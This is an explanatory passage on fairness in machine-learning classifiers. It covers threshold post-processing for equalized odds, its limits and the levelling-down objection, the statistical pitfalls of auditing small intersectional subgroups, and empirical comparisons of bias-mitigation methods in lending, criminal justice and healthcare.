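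Equalized odds requires both rates to match, and no pair of cut-offs in the table achieves that. Hardt and colleagues therefore randomize the cut-offs. If the lender tosses a coin for each B applicant to decide between cut-offs of 50 and 30, B's rates are halfway between the two rows, at 80% and 45%. Mixing cut-offs like this can reach any point between a group's curve and the diagonal line on which reliable and unreliable applicants have the same chance of approval. Engineers then choose the point with the lowest expected loss from errors among those both groups can reach.

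A's curve lies above B's everywhere, so the best common points are on B's curve. If both kinds of error cost the same, the best of them is B's result at a cut-off of 50, with rates of 70% and 30%. The lender can bring A to the same point by approving a random 75% of A's applicants who score at least 50 and a random 25% of those who score less:

true positive rate = 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%

false positive rate = 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30%.

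Without a fairness constraint, the lender would have used a threshold of 50 for everyone. The correction changes nothing for group B, but in group A, 100 fewer reliable applicants and 100 more unreliable ones get loans.

Hardt and colleagues describe another way to reach the same point, using two cut-offs per group. The lender approves everyone above the upper cut-off, rejects everyone below the lower one and decides at random for those in between. With either method, two people from the same group with the same score can get different decisions. Narla encountered this randomness in ThresholdOptimizer, the version of the method in the free software library Fairlearn. Its results changed between otherwise identical runs until Narla made it use the same random numbers each time.

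### Why cut-offs cannot add information

Group B would benefit from a model that better distinguishes its reliable applicants from its unreliable ones, but changing the cut-offs can't provide this. If a reliable and an unreliable applicant from B both score 55, every rule that uses only score and group gives them the same chance of a loan. This means no such rule can do better than B's curve, and the only way to equalize both error rates at B's best point is to make worse decisions about A.

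Hardt and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that an equalized-odds classifier "must classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group". They measured the resulting loss on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. Their hypothetical lender made money on a group of borrowers if at least 82% of them avoided default, so a bad loan cost it about 4.6 times as much as turning away a borrower who would have repaid.

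With one cut-off for all races, the lender earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but Black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. The lender earned 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. The scores were most accurate for white applicants, and the lender could use that extra accuracy under equal opportunity but not under equalized odds, which explains most of the difference in profit between the two. Equalized odds also made it slightly harder for applicants of every race who would not have defaulted to get a loan.

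Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in this cost, because a lender that loses money when its scores predict poorly for one group has a reason to collect better data about that group. They recommend investing in better features and more data first, and adjusting thresholds only when that is no longer an option.

### When correcting a finished model fails

Hardt and colleagues also proved that if the score is the best possible estimate of each person's probability of the outcome, given their features and group, then group cut-offs on that score produce the most accurate classifier that satisfies equalized odds. The classifier is still nearly optimal if the score is only close to the best estimate.

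Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, showed how badly the method can do when that condition fails. Their example has two groups and one feature, which could be whether an applicant has a steady job. Suppose half of all applicants repay. Group alone predicts repayment correctly for 95% of applicants, and job status alone does so for 90%. Among applicants with the same repayment outcome, group and job status are unrelated.

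Suppose a model can use each applicant's group and job, and training it to make as few mistakes as possible leads it to use only the group. It approves everyone in one group, rejects everyone in the other and is wrong 5% of the time, with true positive rates of 100% and 0%. An engineer who then tries to correct the model has only its yes-or-no answers and the group, which are the same information. To satisfy equalized odds, the corrected model has to give everyone the same chance of approval, so it is wrong half the time. A model that used only the job would satisfy equalized odds and be wrong 10% of the time.

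In general, suppose the group fails to match the outcome for a share ε of people and the feature fails to match the outcome for a share 2ε, with ε below 1/4. Then the corrected model's error is at least 50%, while the best fair model's error is at most 2ε.

The failure in this example comes from correcting yes-or-no answers. A model that estimated probabilities would give members of the first group about 99% if they had a steady job and 68% if they did not. For the second group, the figures would be about 32% and 1%. Cut-offs of 80% for the first group and 20% for the second would approve exactly the people with steady jobs. An organisation that buys a model should therefore ask for probability scores.

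But scores are not always enough. Woodworth and colleagues' second example limits the model to a few features, as engineers often do when data are scarce. The best such model again uses only the group, even when it is trained to estimate probabilities. With the numbers above, correcting this model gives an average squared error of 0.25, the same as guessing 50% for everyone. The best fair model of the same kind has an error of at most 0.09.

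Woodworth and colleagues concluded that training has to take fairness into account. They proposed training under an approximate fairness constraint, then using fresh data to correct any remaining gap. But they argued that finding the best fair yes-or-no classifier is computationally intractable in general, so they developed a weaker version of equalized odds that is practical to train for.

### Comparisons with other corrections

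Many later papers claimed to beat threshold adjustment. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that those comparisons were often unfair because researchers usually made threshold adjustment close the gap completely while allowing rival methods to leave some of it open, and because the rival methods often started from a better underlying model.

For the first problem, Cruz and Hardt wrote software that finds the best cut-offs for any permitted gap. In the lending example, a permitted gap of 10 points would mean approving 50 fewer reliable borrowers from group A, instead of 100 fewer. For the second problem, they introduced "unprocessing", which takes each model trained for fairness and chooses the group cut-offs that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This showed how good each model's underlying scores were, so they could compare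 models on equal terms.

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models across 11 tests on six datasets, mostly large US census surveys. Each test compared four ordinary kinds of model with versions that used one of five fairness methods, two that alter the data and three that alter the training. They then picked the model with the most accurate unprocessed scores and varied its group cut-offs. In every test, however large the gap between groups, the result matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error.

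The other methods can still be useful, since on three of the five main census tasks the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Training with one of these methods took about ten times as long as training an ordinary model, and Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation may partly explain such gains.

Cruz and Hardt found no sign of Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples in real data. They think modern models based on decision trees come close to the best possible scores on tabular data of this kind. They did not test images or text, and their five methods did not include Kamiran and Calders's weights, SMOTE or adversarial debiasing.

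Later results are mixed. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared corrections for models trained on artificial records, generated with added noise to protect privacy. Correcting the outputs was the most reliable approach overall, although one of the three output methods gave erratic results. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* favors intervening during training. On the Adult data, equalized-odds correction left a gap of 2.1 points with 80.3% accuracy, while the paper's own training method left a gap of 2.3 points with 83.3% accuracy. The training method's scores also ranked people better, so some of its advantage may come from the underlying model, the problem unprocessing was meant to remove.

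Threshold adjustment also needs no retraining, and it lets engineers directly choose the fairness measure and the permitted gap between groups. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) uses it this way for a model that predicts which patients will stay on medication for opioid addiction.

The main practical drawback is that the standard method needs each person's protected attribute at decision time, but a lender may not have that attribute or may avoid using it for legal reasons. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) removes this requirement by predicting group membership from the other features, so the correction depends on how good those predictions are.

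### The levelling-down objection

In the lending example, enforcing equalized odds took loans away from 100 reliable people in group A without helping group B. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to this kind of result. In one of their examples, a cancer screening model finds fewer cancers in one group, and a hospital can equalize the true positive rates by missing more cancers in the other group.

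Their alternative, a minimum rate for every group, can also be met with group cut-offs. If the lender requires a true positive rate of at least 90%, A keeps its cut-off of 50 and B's falls to 30. The lender then approves 100 more reliable applicants from B and no fewer from A. But the scores are no better than before, so it also approves 150 more unreliable applicants from B. In cancer screening, the equivalent would be more false alarms for patients in the worse-served group.

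These cut-offs also satisfy equal opportunity exactly. The earlier harm came from equalizing both error rates at a point that suited the lender's costs, not from equality alone. Several replies to the objection build on this distinction. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* combines equality with a baseline for each group, below which nobody's benefit may fall, and this rules out levelling down by definition. If the lender applied such a baseline to A's true positive rate of 90%, it could satisfy equalized odds only by approving at least 60% of the unreliable applicants in each group, which few lenders could afford.

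*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) considers only models in which no group can do better without another doing worse. It also shows that adding a fairness penalty during training can produce models that don't meet this condition, so thresholds are not the only cause of levelling down.

A different reply is that critics ask too much of these measures. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) treats both equality and minimum rates as checks for structural injustice between groups, not as complete theories of who should get what. It adds that "levelling up" does not specify what should be above the minimum, just as a demand for equality does not specify what should be equal. *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025) questions the field's usual assumption that unfairness is wrong because it distributes goods such as opportunities unequally.

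Hardt and colleagues' point about incentives is also a possible defence, since a temporary loss might push the decision-maker to build a better model. This defence is plausible for a lender, which loses money on every mistake. It is much weaker for a hospital, because the loss falls on the patients whose cancers it misses.

The objection is weaker when supply is fixed, as with university places, because a place one group loses can go to someone in the other group.

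### Where thresholds narrowed the gap and where they widened it

Narla tested ThresholdOptimizer in eight evaluations covering areas such as criminal justice, lending, law school and healthcare. Two used the same law-school records, so there were seven sources of data. Each evaluation applied the method to two or three kinds of model, making 21 combinations of evaluation and model. The main results concern demographic parity, measured as the difference in the rate of positive predictions between the most and least favoured groups.

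| Gap before correction | Combinations | Narrowed | Widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 to 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Most of the failures in the top row came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the gap between the most and least favoured groups can depend entirely on one such person. When Narla dropped groups with fewer than 30 test records, the gap narrowed in 13 of the 14 combinations. Dropping these groups makes the measurements more stable, but the improved figure leaves out the smallest groups.

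The remaining failure arose because Narla had chosen the thresholds on the same school students' records that the model, a random forest, had memorised in training. A random forest averages many decision trees. The correction widened the gap between girls and boys from 23.5 points to 36.3. Choosing the thresholds on records that the model had not seen reduced the gap to 0.7 points. Engineers who use the method should therefore set some data aside for choosing thresholds.

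Narla suggests measuring the gap before applying a correction, since correcting a small gap may do harm. The evidence for this is limited. The four combinations with small gaps came from only two lending datasets, one of which compared types of business rather than groups of people. The three increases in the gap were also small. The largest was from 0.9 points to 3.1, still well within the 10 points that Narla treats as broadly acceptable.

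A more serious problem appeared in one of those lending datasets, which contained loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. Narla compared borrowers by income. Before the correction, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest, although the poorest quarter's actual default rate was only 1.4 times as high. Afterwards the ratio of predicted defaults was 0.97, almost perfect parity. But the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%. The actual default rate was 20%. The ratio alone would not show that the poorest borrowers, like everyone else, were now far more likely to be turned down.

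Narla cautions that the fairness constraint may not explain all of this, because the goal of the decisions changed at the same time. The original models used a standard cut-off of 50%, whereas ThresholdOptimizer maximised balanced accuracy, which weights both outcomes equally. When 20% of borrowers default, that goal favours a cut-off near a 20% predicted risk, so predicted defaults would probably have risen sharply even without a fairness constraint. Narla did not run the comparison that would separate the two effects. The same problem affects the study's estimates of lost accuracy, which reached 15.9 points for one of the law-school models.

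Measured parity can also hide a change in who gets help. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six corrections on 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. Colleges use models to decide which students an adviser should contact, and usually buy them from vendors, so the researchers worked without access to the model's internals. Five corrections used the model's scores and the students' groups, and the sixth trained a substitute model.

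Here a positive prediction means that a student will finish the programme, so a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts, and a false negative is a successful student who takes up an adviser's time. The corrections moved these errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of the corrections favoured groups that were already advantaged, because the researchers' implementations used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. A college that saw only the adjusted predictions would have been unlikely to notice this.

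## Why fairness on single attributes can miss their combinations

Suppose a lender has records of 100 past applicants from each of four combinations of race and sex. The last two columns give the weights from applying Kamiran and Calders's formula to race and sex together.

| | Approved | Rejected | Weight if approved | Weight if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 70 | 30 | 0.714 | 1.667 |
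| Black men | 30 | 70 | 1.667 | 0.714 |
| White women | 30 | 70 | 1.667 | 0.714 |
| Black women | 70 | 30 | 0.714 | 1.667 |

The lender approved 100 of the 200 men, 100 of the 200 women, and half of the applicants of each race. Demographic parity holds exactly for sex and for race, but approval rates for the subgroups that combine sex and race differ by 40 percentage points.

Reweighting by sex alone changes nothing because sex and approval are already independent in these records, so every weight is 1. The same is true of race. Reweighting by sex and race together gives approved white men a weight of (0.25 × 0.5)/0.175 = 0.714. When all the records are weighted this way, each subgroup counts as 50 approvals and 50 rejections.

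A model trained on the unweighted records can widen the gap. If it learns the four rates exactly and approves everyone whose probability is above 50%, it approves all the white men and Black women and nobody else. Approval is still 50% for each race and each sex. (A logistic regression that uses only race and sex, with no interaction term, would predict 50% for everyone, so the result depends on the type of model.)

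In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) use the mirror image of this classifier, one that accepts only Black men and white women. They use the term "fairness gerrymandering" for cases where a classifier looks fair on each attribute but is very unfair to some combination of them. This can be deliberate or accidental. They found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data.

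Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar who coined the term "intersectionality", argued that Black women face discrimination greater than the sum of the racism Black men face and the sexism white women face. *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) illustrates this with a test of three companies' face-analysis software. Error rates were at most 0.3% for white men, 7.1% for white women and 12.0% for Black men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% for Black women.

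Checks on single attributes can detect a disparity but understate its size. Suppose a lender approves 70% of white men, 60% of white women, 60% of Black men and 20% of Black women, and the four groups are equally large. The approval gap is 25 points by sex (65% against 40%) and 25 points by race, but 50 points between white men and Black women.

The obvious remedy is to measure the combinations directly. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) requires the ratio between the rates of any two subgroups to lie between e^(−ε) and e^ε, where a smaller ε is stricter. The four-fifths rule corresponds to an ε of about 0.22. The 400 records above have a ratio of 70/30, which requires an ε of 0.85.

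### More subgroups from the same records

Every additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of subgroups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* estimates that a European audit might need to cover three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. These give 2,592 subgroups, without counting age. A dataset of 10,000 people would average fewer than four people per subgroup.

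When subgroups are small, large gaps between their measured rates appear by chance. Suppose a model satisfies equal opportunity exactly, with a true positive rate of 70% in every subgroup, and an auditor has data on 30 positives (people with the favourable outcome) from each. Each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/30), or 8.4 percentage points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest measured rates is 17 points among four subgroups and 30 points among sixteen.

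| Yes-or-no attributes | Subgroups | Expected largest gap with 30 positives per subgroup | Expected largest gap with 480 positives in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 points | 3 points |
| 2 | 4 | 17 points | 9 points |
| 3 | 8 | 24 points | 17 points |
| 4 | 16 | 30 points | 30 points |

When each subgroup has 30 positives, adding subgroups widens the gap only because at least one extreme result becomes more likely by chance. The gap grows faster when the total is fixed, because each subgroup also gets smaller.

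Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that the usual summaries of differences between groups, including the largest gap, are too high on average. Bootstrapping, which resamples the data to estimate uncertainty, does not solve this, because resampling adds more random variation. Their corrected measure is the variance between groups minus an estimate of the amount chance adds to it, which is the average squared standard error. In the example above, the subgroups' measured rates would have an average variance of 0.007, all of it due to chance, and the corrected figure would average zero. On the Adult census data, the usual measures indicated statistically significant disparities, but the corrected measure did not.

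### What chance gaps do to audits and corrections

New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues explain in *Auditing the Audits* that the audits report selection rates by race and sex, and divide each rate by that of the most selected category. Suppose a tool selects 70% of applicants from each of four categories in the long run, and an audit covers 30 applicants from each. By chance, the highest measured rate will typically be about 79% and the lowest about 61%. Their ratio is 0.78, so a tool that treats all four categories identically would often fall below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule.

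The published audits rarely report such failures. Gerchick and colleagues cite an earlier study of 13 audit reports in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. But a fifth of the ratios had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups. Lum and colleagues warn that leaving out small groups, as Narla did in one analysis, can further marginalise already marginalised people.

A statistical test can take group size into account. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares each subgroup with everyone else and reports a violation only if the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It uses a standard large-sample test for subgroups with enough records and a Bayesian calculation for the rest. If a model rejects half of the population, this method can show a disadvantage in a subgroup of ten only if at least nine are rejected. If the model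 rejects 90%, the method cannot show a disadvantage in any subgroup smaller than 35, and in a subgroup of 35 it can do so only if everyone is rejected.

The test would easily detect the low approval rate for Black men in the lender's 400 records. With the same approval rates but only ten applicants per subgroup, it would not, because the lender would have rejected only seven of the ten Black men. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, adds that a fixed threshold for acceptable gaps also misses small but statistically clear gaps in large groups.

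Kearns and colleagues account for small subgroups by multiplying each subgroup's gap by its share of the population. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* objects that this lowers the standard for minorities. A 70-point gap in a subgroup that makes up 1% of the data counts as 0.7 points. If the limit is 1 point, no gap in a subgroup below 1% can exceed it. The weighting also discourages collecting more data on small subgroups, because the same gap would count as 14 points if the subgroup grew to 20% of the data.

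The paper instead proposes a minimum level of performance for every subgroup, which leaves open who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the minimum true positive rate is 60%, and a subgroup with 30 positives has a measured rate of 70%. The true rate plausibly lies between 56% and 84%. An "optimist" accepts the model because the data do not show that it falls short, while a "pessimist" rejects it because the data do not show that it meets the minimum. The optimist's rule can reward a company for not collecting data. The pessimist's rule gives it a reason to collect more, and seems the better choice where mistakes could do serious harm.

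Methods that minimise the largest gap between subgroups also act on gaps that arise by chance. If sixteen subgroups each have 30 positives and a true rate of 70%, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 55%. A correction that raises this to 70% in the training data pushes that subgroup's rate among new applicants above 70%, which creates a real gap where there was none.

### Penalising only well-supported gaps

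*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls this problem fairness overfitting and proposes a training method, SAFER, that largely ignores gaps that chance could explain. It uses regularisation, a penalty added to the training loss. An ordinary fairness penalty grows with every measured gap. SAFER's main penalty for each subgroup is approximately

max(0, |gap| − 1.96 × standard error),

where the gap is the difference between the subgroup and everyone else. In the lender's records, the approval rate is 30% for Black men and 56.7% for everyone else (170/300). The gap is 26.7 points and its standard error is 5.4, so the penalty applies to the remaining 16 points. With ten applicants per subgroup, the standard error would be 17 points and the penalty would be zero.

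The full method smooths this formula so that training can adjust the model gradually, and adds a small penalty on all gaps. It also treats the standard error as fixed during each training step, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the estimate less certain.

The usual formula for uncertainty can be misleading for very small subgroups. If all three people in a subgroup get the same prediction, the formula gives zero uncertainty about their rate, and the gap can look almost certain. SAFER therefore estimates the standard error from a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well one shared rate and two separate rates fit the data. In a version for the Adult data that used the usual formula, such subgroups were 2.7% of the total but accounted for 99% of the penalty.

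The main experiments used equal opportunity and measured unfairness by the average "significant excess", the part of each subgroup's gap that chance could not plausibly explain. The table shows the best log loss each method achieved while at least halving this excess. Log loss measures the error in predicted probabilities, and lower is better.

| Dataset | Subgroups | Average positives per subgroup in training | Log loss, SAFER | Log loss, ordinary penalty |
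|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 228 | 5 | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS | 35 | 36 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German credit | 32 | 11 | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 285 | 12 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| US health coverage | 71 | 104 | 0.520 | 0.522 |

SAFER did best on all five datasets, though its advantage was large only on Adult. Adversarial debiasing did not halve the excess on any dataset, but it used a different underlying network, so that comparison is less even. The measure also favours SAFER, which was designed to reduce this excess.

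SAFER's significance test, which ignores gaps that could be due to chance, explains only part of the result. Removing it had no effect on COMPAS and worsened results on Adult only when the penalty was strong. On these two datasets, it mattered more that SAFER penalises gaps in approximate yes-or-no decisions. The ordinary penalty uses average predicted probabilities, which can be equal across groups even when the decisions differ.

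The German credit data provide the clearest evidence for the significance test. Chance could explain almost all of an ordinary model's gaps there. SAFER kept its log loss at about 0.53 even with a strong penalty. Without the significance test, the log loss rose to about 0.69, the same as predicting 50% for everyone.

Because of this caution, SAFER also misses real gaps in small subgroups. In a simulation with a true gap of 15 points, the test detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five positives and in about 95% when it had 120. An ordinary penalty isn't a good substitute, because in subgroups with about six positives it reduced the gap by 9 points in the training data but only 3.7 points in new data.

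*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends classifying such subgroups as unresolved, not as fairly treated. Engineers can collect more data, pool similar groups, or look for other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how the organisation makes its decisions.

### Whether finer groups capture intersectionality

Kong argues that dividing people into ever finer groups misunderstands intersectionality, which is mainly about how systems of oppression such as racism and sexism work together. Face-analysis software performs badly on Black women partly because its training photos include few of them. Kong traces this shortage to the assumptions of the people who collect the photos, the lack of diversity among engineers and the low status of the workers who label data. Equalising the error rates would not change the training photos or the conditions that produced them.

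Kong also sees a dilemma in choosing the groups. If every attribute counts, the groups keep splitting until each contains one person, and 30 yes-or-no attributes already give more than a billion combinations. If engineers stop earlier, their choice of attributes can be as arbitrary as checking only race or only sex. Kearns and colleagues consider only subgroups that simple rules can define. They point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies, so no such classifier can be fair to every possible group. Kong replies that focusing on statistically manageable groups can exclude people who are scarce in the data because of oppression.

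Some people fit none of the categories a system uses. Kong cites the experience of Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary trans feminine person, with airport body scanners. The operator must select "male" or "female", and the machine then flags a body that fits neither template. An audit cannot compare false alarm rates for nonbinary travellers if the system never records them as nonbinary.

Equal rates may not be fair either. In Kong's example, 30 white men and three Black women apply to a philosophy department. Admitting a third of each group gives ten white men and one Black woman, which preserves the field's existing imbalance. Kong calls the removal of statistical gaps "weak" fairness and wants engineers to aim for a "strong" version, in which algorithms help to reduce oppression. This might mean using predictions of reoffending to direct people to support instead of to justify longer sentences.

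This is a convincing objection to treating equal rates as the whole of fairness, but the measurements are still necessary. The evidence that face-analysis software fails Black women comes from comparing subgroups. Kong does not propose abandoning categories and accepts that equalising rates across subgroups is a step forward. Foulds and colleagues also start from "interlocking systems of power and oppression" and still need groups to measure their effects.

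Kong's approach can help auditors choose groups. In another example, a company's Asian male employees with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities have done well, while those with US citizenship and West Coast degrees have not. Auditors cannot tell from the personnel data whether this is discrimination or coincidence. Auditors who know how discrimination works in an industry can choose which combinations to examine before they look at any results. Examining fewer combinations also reduces the gap expected by chance. With 480 positives in total, it falls from 30 points with sixteen subgroups to 9 with four.

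## How the methods perform on intersectional subgroups

Most corrections can handle several protected attributes if engineers treat every combination, such as white women, as a separate group. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested 11 methods with two attributes at once, using five datasets (Adult, COMPAS, credit card clients and two surveys of healthcare use) and four kinds of model. They repeated every experiment 20 times, with a new random split into training and test records each time. The protected attributes were sex and either race or age, each with two values, so there were only four subgroups.

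The study ran two tests. The first corrected for a single attribute, such as sex, and checked whether the gap on the other, such as race, widened. The second corrected for both attributes together and checked whether the widest gap between any two of the four subgroups narrowed. The table shows how often each happened across the combinations of dataset, model and fairness measure.

| Method | One attribute corrected: gap on the other widened | of which large effect | Both corrected: widest subgroup gap narrowed | of which large effect |
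|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 49.2% | 2.5% | 90.0% | 68.3% |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | 22.5% | 3.3% | 85.0% | 51.7% |
| Fair-SMOTE | 88.3% | 63.3% | 56.7% | 38.3% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 64.2% | 40.0% | 36.7% | 31.7% |
| Reject-option classification | 85.0% | 68.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| MAAT | 29.2% | 4.2% | 98.3% | 71.7% |
| FairMask | 50.0% | 18.3% | 93.3% | 68.3% |
| Average of all 11 methods | 57.5% | 29.1% | 63.6% | 44.2% |

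All percentages are shares of all scenarios. An effect is called "large" if it is statistically significant and a randomly chosen run with the correction had a wider (or narrower) gap than a randomly chosen run without it at least 71% of the time. This label does not depend on how many points the gap moved.

Equalized-odds post-processing is a version of Hardt and colleagues' method that randomly changes some of a model's yes-or-no predictions, with different probabilities for each group. MAAT combines a model trained for accuracy with models trained for fairness on each protected attribute. FairMask replaces each person's protected attributes with values predicted from their other features.

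### Correcting for one attribute

Reweighting by one attribute widened the gap on the other about half the time, but almost never by much. This is roughly what we would expect by chance if the weights for sex had little effect on the racial gap. Fair-SMOTE caused more serious harm. Chen and colleagues explain that adding synthetic records to balance one attribute can make the data more unbalanced on another.

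They explain how reject-option classification fails. This method changes decisions near the cut-off, approving people in the disadvantaged group and rejecting people in the advantaged one. If a lender corrects for sex, the borderline applicants tend to be white women and non-white men, since each of these subgroups is advantaged on one attribute and disadvantaged on the other. Suppose the four subgroups are equally large and have the following approval rates.

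| | Before | After correcting for sex |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 60% | 60% |
| White women | 45% | 60% |
| Non-white men | 45% | 30% |
| Non-white women | 30% | 30% |
| Gap between men and women | 15 points | 0 points |
| Gap between white and non-white applicants | 15 points | 30 points |
| Widest gap between subgroups | 30 points | 30 points |

The lender now treats men and women equally, but the racial gap has doubled and non-white women are no better off.

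Equalized-odds post-processing had the fewest side effects. This may be because it randomly changes predictions, which makes them less informative for everyone and so tends to shrink gaps even on attributes the method ignores. The Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of predictive quality suited to unbalanced outcomes, fell by 9.1% on average, which fits this explanation.

Chen and colleagues expected correcting for one attribute to do less damage to fairness on the other where the two were more positively correlated. If everyone who was advantaged on one attribute were advantaged on the other, correcting for either would correct for both. They found this pattern across their ten tasks (a rank correlation of −0.64), but the evidence is thin. The attributes were nearly unrelated in every dataset, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.10. The two healthcare surveys also had almost identical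 correlations, yet correcting for sex widened the gap on the other attribute in 74% of scenarios in one survey and 49% in the other.

### Correcting for both attributes together

Reweighting and equalized-odds post-processing did well when given both attributes. With only four subgroups and thousands of records, even the smallest subgroup usually has enough people for the weights or probabilities to be reliable. Fair-SMOTE also did better than in the single-attribute test, which fits its requirement that engineers list every attribute they want to protect.

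The improvements were frequent but modest. Depending on the fairness measure, reweighting narrowed the widest gap by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points, or between a fifth and a quarter of its original size. Equalized-odds post-processing also narrowed it by nearly 4 points. Adversarial debiasing barely changed the gap in positive predictions and widened the gap in true positive rates by 4.6 points. The study does not explain this result, but the unstable training that Zhang and colleagues described is a plausible reason.

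Chen and colleagues attribute the success of reweighting, MAAT and FairMask to reducing bias in the data before a model can amplify it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Fair-SMOTE also corrects the data but did much worse.

Average accuracy loss rose only slightly, from 2.1% to 2.4%, when the methods corrected for two attributes instead of one. The average loss in F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives found, roughly doubled from 0.8% to 1.7%. Most of that increase came from Prejudice Remover, which penalises predictions that depend on the protected attributes. Its F1 loss grew from 3.4% to 10.4%, while reweighting's F1 score rose slightly.

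A gap can also shrink because the predictions have become less useful for everyone. To check for this, the researchers compared each method with a crude alternative that replaces more and more predictions with the most common outcome. Reweighting offered a better trade-off between fairness and predictive performance than the crude alternative in 76.9% of cases, but the average for all 11 methods was only 52.4%. In 18.4% of cases, a method made both fairness and predictive performance worse.

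*Diversity Drives Fairness*, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), repeated the comparison with German credit data added and with age as a third attribute for COMPAS. Reweighting, Fair-SMOTE and equalized-odds post-processing again narrowed the gaps by an average of 12% to 28%, depending on the method and measure, while adversarial debiasing widened them by 10% to 30%. These results support the earlier ranking, although the two studies share several researchers and most of their datasets.

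### A stroke model tested on other states and later years

Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) report far worse results in *FairSelect*, which presents a toolkit of the same name for testing fairness methods alone and in combination. They count twelve techniques but list eleven, including reweighting, SMOTE and group-specific thresholds. They applied these to seven kinds of model that predict whether patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, will have a stroke within two years.

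Only 22.3% of runs with a single technique reduced the equalized-odds gap between subgroups defined by race and sex, and the average gap grew by 7.2 points. Combining techniques reduced the gap in 26.2% of runs, but the average increase was 16.3 points.

Chen and colleagues drew their training and test records at random from the same data, but in the stroke study the training and test patients differed in several ways.

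| | Patients used for development | Patients used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| States | Arizona, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Pennsylvania, Texas, Wisconsin | Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Michigan |
| Start of the two-year period | 2018–2019 | 2020–2021 |
| Number of patients | 8,777 | 2,383 |
| Black patients | 9.2% | 28.5% |
| Had a stroke within two years | 7.1% | 14.8% |

The techniques may have failed because their corrections were fitted to a different population. Souligne and colleagues report no test on patients from the original states and years, so the study cannot rule out that the techniques would have failed there too. Even if the change of population caused the failure, the study cannot show whether the year, the state, the racial mix or the stroke rate mattered, because all of them changed together.

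Strokes were also rare. If the stroke rate was the same in every subgroup, the development data contained about 29 Black women and 29 Black men who had a stroke. Many of the techniques treat everyone else in the subgroup based on these few cases. The test data would contain about 50 stroke cases in each subgroup, so a measured true positive rate could have a standard error of up to 7 points. The random forest's gap before any correction was only 6.3 points. Chen and colleagues averaged 20 runs before deciding whether a gap had narrowed, but the stroke study reports no repeated runs. Some of its apparent failures and successes are therefore probably due to chance.

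The averages are also hard to interpret because the models' equalized-odds gaps differed so much before correction. The uncorrected decision tree had a gap of 1.00, which normally means a rate of 0% in one subgroup and 100% in another. That is surprising for subgroups of several hundred patients, and the paper does not explain it. A technique can hardly widen a gap that large, but it can easily widen the random forest's small gap.

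The most successful combination used reweighting with an ensemble trained on equal samples from each subgroup. It reduced the random forest's gap from 6.3 to 1.4 points and only slightly worsened its ability to rank patients by risk. Souligne and colleagues chose it after seeing the test results, so the gap would probably be larger for new patients.

The techniques worked better on artificial patients. Each of these datasets had a deliberately added bias, such as wrong labels near the cut-off, that one of the techniques was designed to correct. Single techniques reduced the equalized-odds gap by 1.8 points on average, and combinations reduced it by 3.3. Engineers rarely know which bias they are dealing with in real records.

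Corrections can fail even when subgroups are large. Kennedy, Farayola and colleagues, in *Intersectional Fairness in Healthcare AI*, used 376,357 records from an Irish healthcare organisation to predict which members would be dissatisfied. They divided the members into ten subgroups by race, sex and age, each with at least 9,217 people. Before correction, Asian men aged 65 and over received favourable predictions at 33% of the rate for white men of the same age. Equalized-odds post-processing raised this only to 34%.

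The study grouped the other nine subgroups as "unprivileged" relative to older white men. Kennedy and colleagues do not say whether the post-processing method also pooled these nine. If it did, it could have equalised the average error rates while ignoring differences among the nine.

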